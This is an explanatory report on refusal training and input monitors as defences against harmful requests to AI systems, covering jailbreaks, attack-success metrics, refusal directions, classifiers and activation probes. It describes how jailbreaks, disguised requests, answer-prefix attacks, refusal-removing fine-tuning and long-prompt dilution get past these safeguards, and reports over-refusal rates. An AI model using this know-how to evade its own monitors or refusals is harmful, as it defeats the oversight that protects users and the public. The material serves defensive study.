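# Refusal training and input monitoring as defences against harmful requests to AI systems

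## What are refusal training and input monitoring, and what are they meant to stop?

Refusal training and input monitoring are the two main ways developers keep AI systems from fulfilling harmful requests. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain kinds of requests. An input monitor, which is separate from the model, checks each request and flags or blocks harmful ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, use both.

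Refusal training and input monitoring both have to handle plain requests and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request that gets a model to do what its developer trained it or set it up to refuse. For example, if a model refuses a plain request ten times out of ten but answers a disguised version four times out of ten, the disguise is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one method that works on nearly every harmful request in a domain, such as 95 of 100 questions about toxins, so an attacker who finds one doesn't need to look for another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. OpenAI aims only to make them slow and expensive to find.

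### The path of a harmful request

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant for help producing a toxin. An input monitor assesses the request before the model starts to answer, so it can't take the answer into account. Some monitors analyse the text of the request, while others, called activation probes, analyse the numerical states inside the model as it processes that text.

A monitor only outputs a score or a label, so somebody has to decide how to act on it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available input monitor, leaves that decision to the application, which may let the request through, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user what they meant, log it or pass it to a human reviewer. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, simply admits or rejects the request. The usual practice is to block the request and return a fixed refusal, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench*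 (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages. In its comparison, blocking made the responses safer but left noticeably more requests without a useful reply. Letting the model answer under an added warning and rewriting harmful output afterwards both did better overall. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method similar to the warning. When a monitor flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions that steer the model's response, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the response altogether.

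If the toxin request gets past the monitor, the model's refusal training is the next defence. The model responds based on the whole conversation and any instructions from the operator. It can refuse or, as a newer option, give a safe answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that developers had traditionally trained models either to help fully or to refuse outright, which worked against openly malicious requests but was unreliable when the user hid the purpose. OpenAI now trains its models on the safety of the answer instead, so a model can explain a sensitive subject in general terms and leave out the detail that would make the explanation usable for harm. Refusals can also vary by user. GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

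An output monitor checks what the model has written, before or while the user receives it, so it has evidence that the input monitor lacked. For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, classifiers monitor the model's internal states as it writes. When those states suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses delivery of the text while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. Every conversation also passes through a fast classifier, which picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model, which then sorts the response by type of threat and blocks high-risk responses. OpenAI applies this system to both prompts and outputs, so a real deployment does not always have separate input and output monitors. A monitor that judges an answer together with the request that led to it is called an exchange classifier.

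The request for the toxin may have consequences even if the model produces nothing harmful. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It can then apply stricter blocking to the account, restrict its access to the most sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban it. Anthropic issues warnings and closes accounts, and condenses many interactions into summaries to find misuse that no single message would reveal. OpenAI relies on this last layer in its reasoning about biological weapons. It worries less about a single harmful answer getting through because its hypothesis is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

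An AI system's harmful output may go to a user or directly to a machine. A user who has obtained dangerous text must still find materials, learn skills and act, which takes time and gives others a chance to notice, whereas a machine can act at once. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested 72 language models on harmful instructions for medical robots, points out that a compliant response there starts physical actions that may be irreversible before a person can intervene. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning may still be able to disrupt a months-long weapons project, but will be too late to protect a patient whom the robot has already injured.

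### How to measure a defence

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which it obtains a harmful result within a stated number of tries. If an attack obtains harmful answers to 30 of 100 goals with five tries at each, its success rate at five tries is 30%. Researchers often leave out the number of tries, and the rate means very little without it.

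Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, set out competing definitions of attack success rate. Some researchers divide the number of successes by the total number of attempts. Others count a goal as achieved if any one of n attempts succeeds. If exactly one of ten attempts succeeds for each of 100 goals, the first method gives a rate of 10% and the second gives 100%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, an attacker with n attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, since some goals are much harder than others, but repeating a request still raises the chance of success. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to six models. On average, they obtained harmful answers for 23% of the goals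 with five queries per goal and for 37% with 80. On Vicuna, an old open model with weak refusals, the figure rose from 58% to 98%.

For this reason Luo and Han fix one query budget for all attacks of the same type, and OpenAI reports its tests against adaptive attackers as a curve, where the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n. A developer can also limit n, for example by closing an account after five flagged requests, which prevents further attempts from that account.

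An attack's success rate depends on the whole test setup, even when the number of tries is stated. In *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of prompt security, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat every result as a combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge (the program or person who decides whether an answer was harmful). They found that a low success rate sometimes reflects a model too weak to carry out the disguised request, which can be mistaken for safety.

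Monitors have two measures of their own, recall and the false positive rate. Recall is the share of harmful requests that a monitor flags, so a monitor that flags 80 out of 100 has a recall of 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, so 100 out of 10,000 is a rate of 1%. Both measures are needed, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore sets every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts before comparing recall. On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, that rate would mean 100,000 wrongly flagged each day.

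Over-refusal is the corresponding error in the model, the refusal of a harmless request. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Users cannot easily tell whether the model or a monitor turned them away, and some tests do not separate the two either. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio counted outright blocks and evasive answers together, so these figures do not show whether the model or the monitor caused either change.

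### Three kinds of harmful request

Text misuse is any harmful request for text or code that a person must then use. Much of it, such as spam, fraud and most malware, is not aimed at physical harm. Some of it would help a person do physical harm, and the standard example is a request for weapon-making instructions. From here on, "physical threat" means only a harmful request that the AI system would itself carry out through a machine, such as a robot or a vehicle. A request for bomb-making instructions is therefore text misuse, however deadly the result, while an order to a robot to deliver a bomb is a physical threat. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, GRASP Lab, describes a test in which researchers used a jailbreak to get a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device.

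A model that refuses to write about violence may still commit it. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven leading models on harmful robot instructions, changing only the interface. The models refused 73% of the requests as text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. A refusal rate for text about physical harm therefore cannot be used as a refusal rate for physical threats.

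Defences for robots also need different information from defences for chatbots. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues that safety for chatbots is absolute, since a model should give nobody a bomb recipe, whereas safety for robots depends on context. It gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, which is harmless or dangerous depending on what is under the spout. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, likewise conclude that robots need layered guardrails that take context into account. This contrast is slightly overstated, because context matters for text too. OpenAI, for instance, gives vetted life-science organisations some biological help that it blocks for the general public. The missing context for text is mostly who is asking and why, and a robot's defence needs that information as well as information about the robot's surroundings.

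*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that an attack on a robot succeeds only if it produces commands the robot can execute. A harmful plan full of impossible movements may count as a success in a test of text output, but it does nothing on a real robot. Attack success rates from the two settings are therefore not directly comparable.

### Better alone, or better as an addition

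This report compares how much harm the two defences stop, how many harmless requests they refuse, and how much they cost and delay responses. It also considers whether the ranking is the same for ordinary text misuse, text that helps a person do physical harm, and physical threats. "Which is better" can mean two different things, and the answers can be opposite.

In a hypothetical set of 100 harmful requests, a trained model refuses 90 and answers 10. Monitor A flags the same 90 that the model refuses. Monitor B flags only 20, but these include all 10 that the model would answer. With a model that has no refusal training, A is far better because it stops 90 requests, as many as refusal training does alone, while B stops only 20. With the trained model, A stops no additional requests, while B stops all 10 that the model would have answered.

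A monitor adds no protection when it catches a request that the model would have refused anyway, so Karne measures recall separately on the requests that the model answers and those it refuses. A request counts as answered if the model complies at least once in eight samples. All seven monitors in the main test had lower recall on the answered requests, some slightly and some by a wide margin. This suggests that recall on a general set of harmful requests overstates how well a monitor performs when it is paired with a model trained to refuse.

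Likewise, refusal training behind a monitor helps only with the harmful requests that the monitor misses. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, to try to keep the two from missing the same requests. Its published tests do not show how well this works. The company's main jailbreak tests run the model without the production monitors, so they measure refusal training alone, while SecureBio's test covers the safeguarded system as a whole. To find what either layer adds, a tester would have to run the same requests with and without that layer.

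The relevant questions also depend on who is asking. Luo and Han note that a company building a product on another developer's model usually lacks both the access and the computing power to retrain it, which is why they left training-time defences out of their comparison. Such a company gets the model's refusals as they are, so its only open question is what a monitor would add to them. The model's developer can put money into either defence, so it needs to know what each one contributes.

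## How does a model learn to refuse, and where does refusal break down?

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and nothing in that stage teaches it to refuse requests. If the documents explain how a toxin works, the model learns that too. Developers add refusals later by training the model further on how it should respond, which leaves most of its knowledge in place. A developer can therefore learn what a model is capable of by testing a version that rarely refuses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes one such test, in which a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign.

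### From written examples to rewards

Refusal training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example requests and the responses it should give. Harmful requests, such as "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?", come with refusals. The examples also include harmless requests that look harmful, such as "Which garden plants could poison my dog?", with proper answers. Without these harmless requests, the model could learn to refuse anything that mentions poison.

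Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, write the aim of this step as minimising

−Σ log p(yᵢ | s, qᵢ)

where qᵢ is a request, yᵢ is the response the developer wants, s is any standing instruction and p is the probability that the model gives to the response. A model that gives the wanted refusal a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that example, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.1. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the total. The model doesn't learn an explicit rule this way. It becomes more likely to produce certain words after certain requests, and the developer hopes that this carries over to requests outside the training set.

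Written examples cover only the situations their writers thought of. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, usually by giving each answer a score r so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developer then has the main model write many answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model also picks up the raters' habits, so if they prefer a refusal whenever a topic sounds unpleasant, the main model learns to over-refuse.

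Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced most human judgements about harm with an AI system's. The researchers wrote a short list of principles. The model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against one of the principles and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model used the same principles to compare pairs of answers, which people had done before. Anthropic also wanted an assistant that would explain its objections, because earlier ones often gave evasive stock refusals.

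With these methods, the developer's rules shape the training data, but the model may never be shown the rules themselves. *Deliberative Alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) instead teaches the text of the safety policy to a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI first had a model write out its reasoning with the relevant policy in the prompt, and kept the good examples. It then fine-tuned on those examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model had to recall it. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with a grader that had access to the policy. OpenAI still says that reasoning helps its models follow its policies and resist attempts to get round them.

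OpenAI needed a different reward to train the safe answers it introduced with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes scoring each answer separately for helpfulness and safety, then multiplying the two scores. If a full toxin recipe scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general account of how the toxin affects the body and how doctors treat it might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. This is the highest reward of the three, so the model learns to give help that is safe. Grading becomes harder, however, because the grader has to decide how much detail is too much, whereas before it only had to recognise a refusal.

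GPT-6 Astra's stricter limits for higher-risk accounts also come from training. For users it knows or predicts to be under 18, OpenAI trained the model to apply further limits on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges. The model improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol in those two areas.

Developers now also train models on jailbreaks. OpenAI runs attacker models, including one it calls GPT-Red, against its own models and uses the results as training data. A model trained this way might only learn to recognise the attacks it has seen. To check for this, OpenAI generated half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test with an attacker that had supplied no training data. It also tried attackers that adapt over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training. Astra withstood these attackers better than earlier models, which OpenAI calls promising evidence that the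 robustness generalises.

Similar training has been very effective against prompt injection, a related attack in which the malicious instruction sits in a web page or document that the model reads. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of these attacks in testing and Astra resisted 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about eighteen. OpenAI used its own attacker in this test, and outsiders may find other attacks that work.

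### What the training leaves inside the model

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction sometimes corresponds to a property of the text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in each of 13 open chat models, and found one direction per model that largely controlled refusal. Removing it from the activations mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

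Later findings suggest that refusal is more complicated than a simple switch. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) identified several directions that affect refusal, some of which work independently of each other. However many directions a given model has, refusal seems to depend on a small part of what goes on inside it.

Zhao and colleagues found, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), that the model represents harmfulness along a separate direction from refusal. It encodes harmfulness most clearly at the end of the user's instruction, and refusal at the end of the whole prompt, just before the answer begins. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction made the model treat a harmless request as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction made it refuse without changing its assessment of the request. Some jailbreaks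 weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact, so training may fail to make a model refuse a request that it has internally classed as harmful.

Refusal is also fragile because it depends on how a response begins. Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), found that safety training mostly changes the first few words. The model learns to open with a stock apology, and the rest of the refusal follows from it. Yeo and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with attacks that control how the answer begins. The attacks succeeded on 41% of harmful goals with Llama and 56% with Qwen, although both models had refused the same requests when asked plainly.

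### Why jailbreaks get through

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two explanations for why safety training fails, and both remain standard. The first is that a model's objectives compete. Developers train the same model to follow instructions, continue text plausibly and avoid harm. These objectives are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can word the request so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or abandoning a role. The model answers if its tendency to be helpful is stronger than its tendency to avoid harm.

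Their other explanation is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. A model trained on a vast range of text can follow rare languages, codes and odd formats, but its refusal examples are far fewer and mostly in ordinary prose. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. Hong and colleagues list ciphers, translation and computer code among the disguises that exploit a model's grasp of unusual input.

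Wei and colleagues did not expect that making models larger would solve these problems on its own. A larger model can understand harmful requests in more disguises, so it has more to learn to refuse as its abilities grow. They argued that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Yeo and colleagues found that disguising harmful requests can make them far more likely to succeed. They put 100 harmful instructions to Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and counted an attempt as a success only if a judge model gave the answer the highest possible score for harm. None of the plain requests succeeded. When an automated attacker reworded the requests, the success rate was 88% on Llama, 99% on Qwen and 98% on GPT-4.1-mini.

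More ordinary refusal training did not close the gap. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on additional undisguised harmful requests paired with safe responses, and the same attack then succeeded 98%, 100% and 96% of the time. The extra training apparently made Llama more vulnerable. Defences other than retraining can also backfire. Hong and colleagues found cases in which adding a defence turned a safe output into a harmful one.

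Training on a different kind of example did help. Yeo and colleagues took 100 disguised requests and had a larger model write out the hidden intention behind each one, followed by a safe response. They mixed in at least five harmless requests for every disguised one, also with the intention written out, so that the model would not treat the exercise itself as a sign of danger. The trained models stated what the user seemed to want before responding. The rewording attack's success rate fell to 19% on Llama, 22% on Qwen and 40% on GPT-4.1-mini, and the models refused fewer harmless requests than under the competing defences. Another attack, allowed 200 tries, still succeeded on 49% of the goals with Qwen. An attacker who designs a method around this defence may succeed more often.

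Just a hundred disguised requests were enough to improve resistance to disguises that the models had not seen in training, which is encouraging for Wei's second explanation. This result does less to settle the first, because a model that correctly states a harmful intention still has to give that intention more weight than the instruction to help.

### What the newest models refuse

Refusal training now works on nearly all plain harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a harmless response rate of 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, scored 99.78%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's model card. If the tests were similar enough to compare, failures fell from about 27 in 1,000 for Opus 4 to about 2 in 1,000 for Opus 4.5.

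The commentary treats this test as saturated, meaning that models score too high on it to be told apart, and focuses on over-refusal instead. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, more than its predecessors Opus 4.1 (0.13%) and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.05%). The wrong refusals mainly concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. These rates are all tiny, but they are very weak evidence of how well a model resists jailbreaks. In an Anthropic test published in 2025, a Claude model without classifiers blocked only 14% of jailbreaks.

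Results since then have been mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses, with over-refusal among the lowest of its recent models. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did slightly worse than Opus 5 on such requests, mainly those about illegal substances. Anthropic found that it did better in longer conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card does not specify whether external classifiers were on for these tests.

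The trade-off between refusing too little and too much is clearer in tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In Anthropic's tests on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without its production safeguards. The released model also has cyber classifiers, which may block requests that the model doesn't refuse. Anthropic has temporarily set these classifiers with a wider safety margin than usual.

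OpenAI claims to have improved on both counts with GPT-6 Astra. It tested the model without system-level safeguards on difficult conversations based on real use, chosen because existing models were not yet handling them ideally. OpenAI found that Astra responded at least as safely as GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. Astra also did better on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. These conversations are hard for any refusal training to address because evidence of the user's intent builds up slowly, and some of it may be in earlier conversations. OpenAI therefore also tests the model with a safeguard that gathers safety signals from across a user's conversations.

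OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one request in twelve still got through. The system card's jailbreak tests ran with the production classifiers off. OpenAI attributes the increase to new training methods, but part of it may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to get past earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on them.

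The best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts on SecureBio's biology test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* attributes this to model-level and system-level safeguards working together.

### Who can train refusals in, and who can train them out

Refusal training requires access to the model's weights, computing power for a training run and tests afterwards to check that nothing else has got worse. If somebody finds a new jailbreak after release, the developer has to collect examples of it, retrain the model and release a new version. The developer must also check that the new version handles old problems as well as the last one did, which OpenAI does by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

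A company that builds on another developer's model can still write safety instructions for the model to read before each conversation. These sometimes help substantially, but the benefit varies widely between models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the model receives such instructions, than through the programming interface, where it receives none. In tests by Yeo and colleagues, a written reminder to behave responsibly cut the rewording attack's success rate from 88% to 48% on Llama but only from 99% to 97% on Qwen. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies examples and the developer does the training on its own servers.

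A model's learned refusals are part of its weights, so anyone who copies the model gets them without installing or running anything else. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the person who downloads one can choose not to run a separate monitor.

The same person can also train the refusals away. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on 100 harmful instructions with compliant answers, which raised the share of harmful requests that got fully harmful answers from zero to 71% for Llama and 70% for Qwen. Someone with the weights can also suppress the refusal direction directly, without retraining. The model's ability to recognise harm may survive these changes better than its refusals do. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal harmfulness signal.

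Refusals can also weaken by accident. Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), found that training on ordinary, harmless data could make a model less likely to refuse. Hong and colleagues' review includes cases where changes meant to improve a model's efficiency silently disabled its safety mechanisms. A company that adapts an open model for customer service therefore can't assume it will still refuse the requests it refused in its developer's tests.

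Whether training can make refusals harder to remove depends partly on who controls the later fine-tuning. After Yeo and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen to state the user's intention, fine-tuning on harmful examples no longer produced any fully harmful answers, but the researchers had mixed ten safety examples into the harmful data. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service could add such examples to every customer's data and can also screen what customers submit. Because OpenAI screens fine-tuning data automatically, Yeo and colleagues did not try harmful fine-tuning on GPT-4.1-mini. Someone trying to remove the refusals from a downloaded copy faces no such screening and has no reason to add the safety examples.

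## How does an input monitor decide which requests to stop?

An input monitor doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can add, change or remove one without retraining the model. Most monitors score each request and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Designs differ in what they read and how much computing they need. For a given design, the threshold determines how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless users the service turns away.

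### Rules and improbable text

The simplest monitors follow fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a pattern that picks out phone numbers. *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a review of monitors and similar defences, says that rules need little computation and are easy to inspect but are weak against jailbreaks that match no known pattern. A rule against the words "nerve agent" would miss a misspelling, and it would also block a request from a student who used the words when writing about the Tokyo subway attack.

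Other early monitors measured perplexity, which is how improbable a language model finds a text. The model gives each token (a word or part of one) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁))

The perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000. Some automated attacks add strings of characters that nobody would write, which raises the perplexity.

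*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that blocked high-perplexity requests to small open models. A second version measured perplexity in short stretches, so that a long readable prompt would not mask a short run of gibberish. Attack strings optimised for lower perplexity almost always passed the first version, but only 20% passed the second. The filter also flagged ordinary instructions, and the paper calls it heavy-handed when used alone.

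A perplexity filter is no help against an attacker who writes fluent prose. In Google's tests of defences against prompt injection, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. Computer code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so the filter may block people who use them for ordinary work. Its advantage is that it needs little extra computation, since the model calculates these probabilities anyway. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) found that a perplexity filter barely protected a small Qwen model. Requests for malware succeeded 91% of the time without the filter and 84% with it, and the success rate of one set of readable jailbreaks fell only from 51% to 50%.

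### Classifiers trained on examples

A text classifier sorts requests by their meaning. Its developer collects requests labelled harmful or harmless and trains a model to predict the labels. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are language models adapted in this way. Llama Guard classifies text as safe or unsafe and assigns unsafe text to a category of harm. WildGuard (2024) classifies both requests and responses, and also detects when a model has refused.

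The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how such a classifier is built. The team gathered more than 1.19 million examples, about two-fifths of them requests and the rest responses. Where examples had no label, several language models assigned one by vote, with a small set of human labels as a reference. The team also paired harmful requests with harmless ones of similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Without these pairs, the classifier might have learned to treat "how to make" as a sign of danger.

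Qwen3Guard labels a request safe, unsafe or controversial. To find controversial examples, its developers trained some models to be strict and others to be permissive, and labelled an example controversial when the two groups disagreed. A company using the monitor can treat controversial requests as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The choice of mode changes the test results. The team reports F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. The largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on a test called Aegis. On ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The monitor was the same throughout, so much of the difference probably comes from how each test defines harmful requests. The report's average of 90.0 for English requests uses the better mode for each test, but a company has to choose a mode before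 it knows which requests will arrive.

### Models that apply a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier has to infer the rules behind its labels from examples. Gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies to the content, and gives a verdict with its reasoning. For example, a gaming forum could write a policy against discussing cheats, and a review site could write one against fake reviews. Either could change its policy without retraining the monitor.

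OpenAI developed the method for an internal monitor called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. The company often releases a new model with a strict policy, then adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks.

This flexibility takes computing power, and in some launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on a test that counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the content correctly under every policy it was given. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and the general model from which OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard scored 32.5%. Accuracy on any single policy would be higher. The written reasoning can also contain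 rules that are not in the policy, so a plausible explanation does not guarantee a correct verdict.

### Harmful content and signs of an attack

A monitor can look for harmful content or for signs that a user is trying to bypass the model's safeguards. A plain question about making a nerve agent is harmful but contains no trick. A user who tries to override the model's earlier instructions so that it answers in rhyme probably means no harm. A perplexity filter can catch only certain tricks, while a classifier trained only on plain harmful requests may miss the same requests when they are disguised.

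The monitor Qwen3Guard has eight categories of harmful content, including violence and self-harm, and a "jailbreak" category for explicit attempts to override the model's instructions. The jailbreak category applies only to requests. Qwen3Guard classifies a response by the harm it could do, regardless of how the user obtained it.

A monitor can also work out what the user wants before judging the request. Hong and colleagues class this separately from monitoring that analyses the text itself. SelfDefend, one of the systems in Wang and colleagues' review, summarises the intention behind a request and then decides whether it is a jailbreak. Yeo and colleagues trained models to do much the same before answering.

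### Google's probes for Gemini

These monitors all work from the text, whereas an activation probe uses activations the model already produces, so it adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

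*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

The probes take the activations from one layer near the middle of Gemini. In the simplest design, the score for a request is

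(1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j and w is a list of learned weights. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives each token a score, and the probe averages these over the n tokens. After a fixed adjustment, a standard function converts the average into a number between 0 and 1 for comparison with the threshold.

Averaging token scores works badly when a harmful request is buried in a long prompt. If 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and 980 harmless ones score −1 each, the whole prompt averages −0.88. When Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests among large amounts of ordinary code, the averaging probe missed 99% of them.

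Other probes use the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. One of these missed only 0.4% of the buried requests but wrongly flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts. A prompt can contain up to a million tokens, so there is a fair chance that one will score highly by accident. The design selected for further tests takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3.03% of the buried requests and wrongly flagged 1.23% of the long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. Training another probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

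Kramár and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, to identify attacks among the requests. The selected probe did about as well on plain requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests wrongly flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
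| Plain harmful requests missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful, missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Harmful requests rewritten to hide their purpose, missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe was better at catching known jailbreaks, but it missed about twice as many requests whose purpose emerged gradually or was hidden in a story. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence, but Google drew on their findings for the probes it now uses in Gemini.

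### From a score to a decision

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. To balance these errors, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to the share of ordinary requests wrongly flagged, 5 to the share of attacks missed, and 2 to the share of harmless cybersecurity requests wrongly flagged. They then picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of examples.

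An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The design selected with that weight wrongly flagged 0.21% of ordinary coding requests instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.71% of plain harmful requests instead of 8.58%. Goren and colleagues also put more weight on avoiding wrong flags. Their monitor, which uses the model's refusal direction among other signals, flagged a request to one Qwen model only if it scored above 0.88 out of 1.

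Developers worry a lot about false positives because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90 of the harmful ones (a recall of 90%). If the monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags are correct. If the rate is 0.05%, it wrongly flags about 500, and about 15% of its flags are correct.

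In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

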